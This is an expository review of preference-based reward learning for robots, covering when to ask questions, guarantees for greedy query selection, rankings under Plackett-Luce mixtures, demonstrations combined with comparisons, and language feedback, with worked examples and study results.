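The stopping rule applies to a teaching session, where the person has set aside time for questions. A robot that is already at work has to decide whether to interrupt. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) let the robot ask about two possible next actions, but only if the answer is likely to improve what it does.

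Suppose a self-driving car is stuck behind a slower one and estimates that its passenger is equally likely to be impatient or cautious. Overtaking is worth 10 to an impatient passenger and 0 to a cautious one, while slowing down is worth 4 to an impatient passenger and 8 to a cautious one. Without asking, the car would slow down, for an expected value of 6. If it asked and got a reliable answer, it could always do what the passenger wanted, for an expected value of 9, so the question is worth 3. On an empty road, both kinds of passenger want the car to carry on, so the question is worth nothing, even though the answer would reveal just as much about the passenger. The robot asks only when the value of its best question exceeds a threshold.

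(The formula printed in the paper takes the best action separately for every possible ω before averaging, which would make every question worth exactly zero. The verbal description, in which the robot has to settle on one action, is presumably what the researchers meant.)

To make these calculations quickly enough, the robot learns in advance how valuable each action is under many possible preferences. While it works, it only has to update its belief about which of these preferences the person has.

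In a driving simulator, 22 people tried this method, one that asked when the car was uncertain about the value of its best action, and one that asked at random. The averages were as follows:

| | Value of the answer | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 8.24 | 10.33 | 8.81 |
| Repeated questions | 0 | 8.51 | 1.03 |
| Asked at important points (seven-point scale) | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.23 |
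| Deviation from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |

The difference in the number of questions means little, because the researchers had tuned the methods in simulation to ask about equally often. More interestingly, participants rated the timing of the questions significantly better with this method than with either alternative, and the car never asked the same question twice in a row. On the other ratings, such as how well the car drove, the method scored significantly higher than random questions but not significantly higher than the uncertainty method.

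The method's main practical limitation is that it assumes an immediate answer. A driver in city traffic may need several seconds to understand the question, and by then the situation may have changed. The researchers suggest predicting which questions will be valuable several steps ahead.

### Guarantees for greedy choice

All of these methods are greedy, meaning the robot looks for the best next question or batch without planning the whole conversation. The researchers tried to prove that this works almost as well as perfect planning, but the proofs were weaker than they first looked.

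The 2018 paper proves that, with either the top-ten method or successive elimination, the robot removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best possible strategy if it asks b·ln(1/ε) times as many questions, where b is the batch size. Reaching 95% with batches of ten takes 30 times as many questions. The number is so high because the proof counts only the single best question, which both methods always keep, and assumes that the other b − 1 remove nothing. The proof therefore cannot show any benefit from a well-chosen batch. A question with identical options also removes a lot of volume, so the guarantee is a poor measure of what the robot learns.

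The 2019 paper gives a similar bound for information gain when the robot asks one question at a time: ln(1/ε) times as many questions, or three times as many to reach 95%. The proof uses submodularity, a mathematical form of diminishing returns. If the robot fixes a list of questions in advance, adding a question to a longer list never yields more information than adding it to a shorter one. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, point out that this does not hold when the robot adapts its questions to the answers. Diminishing returns then hold only on average, and one surprising answer can make a later question more valuable.

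Suppose that the robot gives candidate X a probability of 90% and candidates Y and Z 5% each, and that the person always answers correctly. The first question separates X from the other two, and the second separates Z from the other two. At the start, the second question is worth 0.29 bits. If the first answer rules out X, the robot has to choose between Y and Z, and the second question is worth a full bit. Averaged over both possible first answers, its value falls to 0.1 bits. But a robot that adapts can skip the second question in the 90% of cases where the first answer confirms X and makes it useless.

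Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, studied how to choose tests that identify which class a hypothesis belongs to, a problem that also covers noisy answers. They show that in some cases, greedily maximizing information gain about the classes takes at least on the order of n / log n times as many tests as the best plan, where n is the number of hypotheses. This happens because several tests can be very useful together even though each looks nearly worthless alone. These cases are contrived, and Myers and colleagues still use information gain because it works well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues had already acknowledged in their 2020 journal version that the objective is "only submodular, but not adaptive submodular".

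However, the journal version keeps the stopping rule, along with a proof of optimality that assumes no later question can be worth more than the best one now. The proof therefore seems to have the same weakness. This is an inference, but the example with X, Y and Z supports it. If every question carries a penalty of 0.5 bits, the first question yields 0.47 bits and the second 0.29, so a robot following the rule stops immediately. A robot that asked the first question anyway, and the second only after a surprise, would gain 0.57 bits on average, with an average penalty of 0.55. The loss from stopping is tiny here, but it grows if a surprise leaves more possibilities open. With 16 unlikely candidates sharing the same 10%, and four questions that can tell them apart, the loss would be 0.17 bits. The rule is still a sensible way to avoid pointless questions, but it can make a robot stop too early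 when the robot is confident and wrong.

Batches avoid part of this problem, because the robot chooses all the questions in a batch before it sees any answers. If it built the batch by repeatedly adding the question that most increased the joint information gain, submodularity would guarantee at least 63% of the information in the best possible batch. The batch methods above use distances and determinants as shortcuts, so they lack that guarantee. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) choose batches of comparisons using optimal experimental design, a statistical theory of which measurements to take. They prove bounds on how much reward the robot loses while it learns and on how good its final behaviour is, provided it can reliably find good behaviour for any given reward.

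## Asking for rankings and other richer answers

The methods so far assume that every answer reflects the same set of preferences. Myers and colleagues give an example where this fails. A robot has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, so the robot might knock something off. The top shelf has some room but usually holds cooked meals, and the bottom shelf has plenty of room but holds toys. People disagree about which is best, and the robot isn't told whose answer it is getting.

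If the robot fits a single reward to everyone's answers, the result may suit nobody. Suppose half the people would give the top shelf 3 points, the middle 2 and the bottom 0, and the other half would give 0, 2 and 3. The averages are 1.5, 2 and 1.5, so the robot chooses the middle shelf, which is nobody's favourite. Opposite preferences can also cancel out. If half of a car's passengers want it to go faster and half want it to go slower, the learned weight on speed will be close to zero, so speed will have almost no effect on how the car chooses to drive.

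Myers and colleagues want the robot itself to group unlabelled answers by aim. If each person's answers were kept separate, the robot would have to learn about everyone from scratch, and one person can have several aims. For example, a usually timid driver may drive more aggressively when in a hurry. Labelling the answers by aim is no easier, because somebody would have to decide where timid driving ends and aggressive driving begins.

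### Why pairs are not enough

Consider two populations that never make mistakes:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by one half | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| Ranking by the other half | C, B, A | C, A, B |
| Answers to any pair | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Favourite of the three | A or C | B or C |

A robot that asks only about pairs gets the same split from both populations, however many questions it asks, and would also get it from people who have no preferences and choose at random. It could distinguish the two populations by asking for a single full ranking.

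Pairs can sometimes identify the groups. Suppose half the people care only about speed and half only about distance from other cars. If two trajectories differ only in speed, the faster one can never get more than 75% of the votes, because the people who care only about distance choose at random. Under a single linear reward, its share would approach 100% as the difference in speed grows, so the ceiling at 75% shows that there are two groups. Myers and colleagues claim only that pairs cannot identify the groups in some cases, such as when the groups have opposite preferences.

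Part of the problem is that the answers are anonymous. If answers to one question split 50/50, the people may be permanently divided, they may all be inconsistent, or they may be indifferent and forced to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that asking the same person again separates the first case from the other two. Two different people disagree half the time in all three cases, but nobody contradicts themselves in a permanently divided group. In general, the rate at which two people disagree exceeds the rate at which one person contradicts themselves by τ/2, where τ is the variance between people's average answers, with each answer coded as +1 or −1. Separating inconsistent people from indifferent ones requires an option to decline, much like "About Equal".

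Repeating a question would not help with the two populations in the table, because the people in each would remain divided on every pair. The robot would have to link one person's answers to different questions, which a ranking does in a single answer. A ranking also works for someone whose aims change from day to day, as long as those aims stay the same during the ranking.

Pairwise comparisons have similar limits in other settings. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that they are not enough to recover a model in which the rewards of different options are correlated, but that choices of the best of three options are enough. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the same difficulty in training language models on pairwise answers from people with different preferences.

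### A ranking as a series of choices

Myers and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, each following the softmax model. The person picks the best of K trajectories, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the person picks A first with probability 0.67 and then picks B over C with probability 0.73. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is the product, 0.49.

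To allow for disagreement, the model has M reward functions instead of one. Each has its own weights ω_m and an unknown share α_m of the answers. The probability of a ranking x, with trajectories ξ₁ to ξ_K in order from best to worst, is

P(x) = Σ_m α_m · Π_i [ exp(ω_m·Φ(ξ_i)) / Σ_{j≥i} exp(ω_m·Φ(ξ_j)) ]

Suppose that 60% of the answers come from the group above and 40% from a second group with the opposite rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The second group would produce the ranking A, B, C only 2% of the time, so the overall probability of that ranking is 0.6 × 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.30. If the robot knew these rewards and shares, it could infer with 97% confidence that the ranking came from the first group. But it doesn't know the groups' rewards at the start, so it has to learn the rewards, the shares and the likely source of each answer together.

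The belief now covers all the weights and shares, and it has several peaks, partly because swapping the names of two groups leaves every prediction unchanged. A single run of the Metropolis algorithm can stay too long around one peak, so the researchers run 100 separate chains for 200 steps each and keep only the last point of each chain.

The robot chooses the set of trajectories with the highest information gain about all of these unknowns at once. A question with six trajectories has 720 possible answers, so the robot estimates the information gain by drawing one simulated ranking for each of its 100 samples. 1,000 trajectories can form more than 10¹⁵ sets of six, too many to check, so the robot starts from some set and repeatedly tries replacing one trajectory with another.

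### How many trajectories a ranking needs

Even with unlimited data, rankings can separate the groups only if they are long enough. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, studied people who rank a fixed set of items, and Myers and colleagues extended their result to questions that each show K trajectories from a larger set. The rankings identify the M reward functions and their shares if

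M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial. With six trajectories the limit is 2! = 2 groups, with eight it is 3! = 6, and with ten it is 4! = 24. The guarantee is "generic", meaning that it can fail for exceptional combinations of rewards and shares, which a random draw would almost never produce. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards doesn't change its rankings, so the robot can't learn that constant.

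The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because Zhao and colleagues also proved that rankings of four items always identify two groups, although the formula guarantees only one. With two groups, a designer could show four videos instead of six, which would reduce the possible answers from 720 to 24.

Some answers that take less effort than a full ranking would also work. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, show that two groups are identifiable if people only pick their favourite, as long as the questions include sets of two, three and four options. However, the robot would probably need many more of these answers than rankings.

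### Tests in simulation and with people

Myers and colleagues first checked whether one reward function was enough for mixed data. They simulated 100 pairs of people with random weights, who answered 15 random questions with six trajectories each. With two reward functions, the error in the learned weights fell as answers came in. With one, the median error hardly changed and the average error rose, mostly because of pairs with very different preferences.

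They then compared ways of choosing the questions, using 75 simulated pairs. In Lunar Lander, information gain needed about 35% less data than random questions to predict rankings equally accurately, and 60% less than volume removal, which did worse than choosing at random. On the Fetch task, it needed about 25% less data than either alternative but did not recover the weights significantly better, perhaps because the robot had only 351 trajectories to choose from. The researchers also trained Lunar Lander controllers on the learned rewards, and information gain led to better performance than random questions (p < 0.05).

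In the first of two online studies, 24 people ranked Lunar Lander trajectories. Before each question, they were instructed either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible. One instruction appeared 60% of the time and the other 40%, and the learning algorithm had no data on which one a person had received. In the second study, 26 people worked in pairs on the banana task, ranking videos of a real Fetch arm according to their own preferences. Each person or pair answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 random ones in mixed order, then 10 more to test the predictions. Questions chosen by information gain required about 35% less data than random questions in Lunar Lander and 10% less with Fetch, and learning was significantly faster in both (p < 0.05).

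The Fetch study tests real disagreement better than the Lunar Lander study, because the Lunar Lander participants were following instructions. Neither the studies nor the simulations compared rankings with pairwise comparisons, so the case for asking people to rank trajectories is theoretical.

An additional analysis used people's answers to the random questions to compare two reward functions with one. In Lunar Lander, the average log-likelihood was −5.91 with two rewards and −8.23 with one, a clear difference. With Fetch, the scores were −4.70 and −5.21, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). Guessing uniformly among 720 rankings would score −6.58. Compared with that, two rewards roughly doubled the typical probability of the correct ranking in Lunar Lander, while the single reward did worse than guessing. But the single reward was crude, because it used only each person's first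 choice and fixed the length of the weight vector. A single reward fitted to the full rankings would probably have done better.

The designer must choose M in advance, which is hard if nobody knows how many kinds of driver there are. The researchers tested this with five simulated groups and questions with six trajectories each. The robot did best when it assumed five or seven groups, less well with three, and worst with one. Only the one-group result was significantly worse. This suggests that it is better to guess high, at least in a synthetic task with three features.

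The five-group test lies outside the paper's guarantee, which covers only two groups when K is 6. Zhao and colleagues proved that some mixtures of four or more groups cannot be separated using rankings of six items. The method still clearly beat the alternatives in the test. The inseparable mixtures may be rare, and the linear reward may rule many of them out because it links the rewards of all 1,110 trajectories.

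### What a ranking costs the person

A ranking of six trajectories can provide up to log₂ 720, or about 9.5 bits, compared with 1 bit for a pair. As with pairs, the actual yield is lower. The ranking also takes more work, because sorting six items by comparing two at a time can require ten comparisons, so it offers no advantage per judgement. It does require watching fewer videos, six instead of as many as twenty for ten separate pairs.

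It is not yet clear whether people find this easier. They have to keep six videos in mind, and choosing the middle places may involve the close calls that "About Equal" was designed to avoid. Myers and colleagues let participants replay the videos and undo their clicks. They measured how well the robot predicted rankings, but not how long the rankings took or how tiring they were. They acknowledge that ranking might take too much time when there are many groups, and suggest starting with other kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations.

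### Demonstrations first, comparisons after

A demonstration covers a whole task at once but is often imprecise, whereas a comparison can settle a specific detail. Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, combined the two in a method called DemPref. A person first demonstrates the task, and the robot gives more weight to reward functions under which the demonstration scores highly:

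P(ω | demonstration) ∝ P(ω) · exp(β ω·Φ(ξ))

The number β measures how much the robot trusts the demonstration, and the designer usually keeps it small. The robot then uses this belief to choose its comparison questions.

In their 2020 journal version, Bıyık and colleagues argue that the robot should see the demonstration before it asks questions. The robot has no influence over the demonstration, so asking questions first wouldn't make the demonstration more informative. But the robot chooses its questions, and it can choose better ones after seeing the demonstration. At worst, it could ignore the demonstration and ask the questions it would have asked anyway.

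This argument is sound for a single question. For a series, the proof assumes that better-informed greedy choices always yield at least as much information in total. That doesn't follow, because the best next question may not belong to the best series. In simulations with one perfect demonstration and 15 questions, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better on all four tasks.

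Having a demonstration at all mattered much more. With one demonstration and ten questions, the simulated learner reached an alignment score that, without a demonstration, took 30 questions on Driver, 35 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Fetch. Extra demonstrations helped less reliably. On Fetch, where good demonstrations are harder to give, the robot learned more slowly with three than with one, because the extra demonstrations made it too confident in the wrong weights.

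Fifteen people then taught a real Fetch arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. They used either five demonstrations, or DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged the robot taught with DemPref better at the task and preferred teaching that way (p < 0.05 for both). The robots that had learned only from demonstrations sometimes put so much weight on avoiding the obstacle that they never reached for the goal. But participants did not find DemPref significantly easier (p = 0.297), and several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question. The study had no group that used comparisons alone, so the evidence that a demonstration saves questions comes from simulated users.

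### Language and other natural feedback

Someone who watches a robot arm pass over a hot pan can tell it to stay farther from the stove. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) use such remarks to learn a reward function in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*. They first train a model on pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first. The model turns trajectories and sentences into vectors, so that adding the vector for "move farther from the stove" to a trajectory's vector gives the vector of an imaginary trajectory that is farther from the stove.

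The robot learns from each remark that the person would prefer the imaginary trajectory to the one they saw, as it would from an ordinary comparison. Because the person mentioned the stove and not, say, the speed, the robot also infers that this change would probably improve the reward more than the others they could have asked for.

Ten people taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon, using 20 rounds of language feedback and 20 of comparisons. Language led to better-rated behaviour over the course of learning (p < 0.05) and survey scores that were 23.9% higher on average. A language round took 11.3% less time, including typing, because people watched only one trajectory. Nine of the ten were satisfied with the time efficiency of language, and only one with that of comparisons. However, more people found comparisons convenient (eight) than language (six).

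Both methods used random trajectories, so the study doesn't show that language beats well-chosen comparisons. The researchers also had to collect 321 trajectories and 496 sentences beforehand for this one kitchen scene, and the robot can understand only remarks about objects in that data.

Bıyık's 2025 overview of this research, *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, describes learning from language as almost twice as fast as learning from pairs. That is a much bigger gain than the 11.3% saved per round, so the figure presumably also reflects fewer rounds.

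Bıyık, who has spent years making comparisons more efficient, writes in the overview that feedback that is easy to give, such as comparisons, often requires "many more rounds of interaction, which is itself impractical for non-expert end-users". A summary of Bıyık's 2025 conference talk, *Efficient Robot Learning via Interaction with Humans*, likewise calls comparisons "still data-hungry". One response is to get more information from each comparison by asking how much better an option is, or whether the person wants more or less of some attribute.

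Another approach is to use things people do anyway. HAND, a method from Bıyık's group, takes one video of a person's hand doing a task, finds similar movements in the robot's existing recordings and trains the robot on those. It can teach a long task in under four minutes. MILE learns from when a person takes control of the robot. It assumes that people step in when they expect their own action to be better than the robot's by enough to justify the effort, so the robot also learns when they leave it alone. The group has also used eye gaze to show a robot which parts of a scene matter.

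These methods spare the user much of the work by relying on data collected in advance, which makes sense if many users can share that data. HAND and MILE also train the robot's behaviour directly instead of learning an explicit reward function. That may be enough to get a robot to use someone's coffee machine, but it doesn't give the robot a way to trade speed against safety in a new situation.
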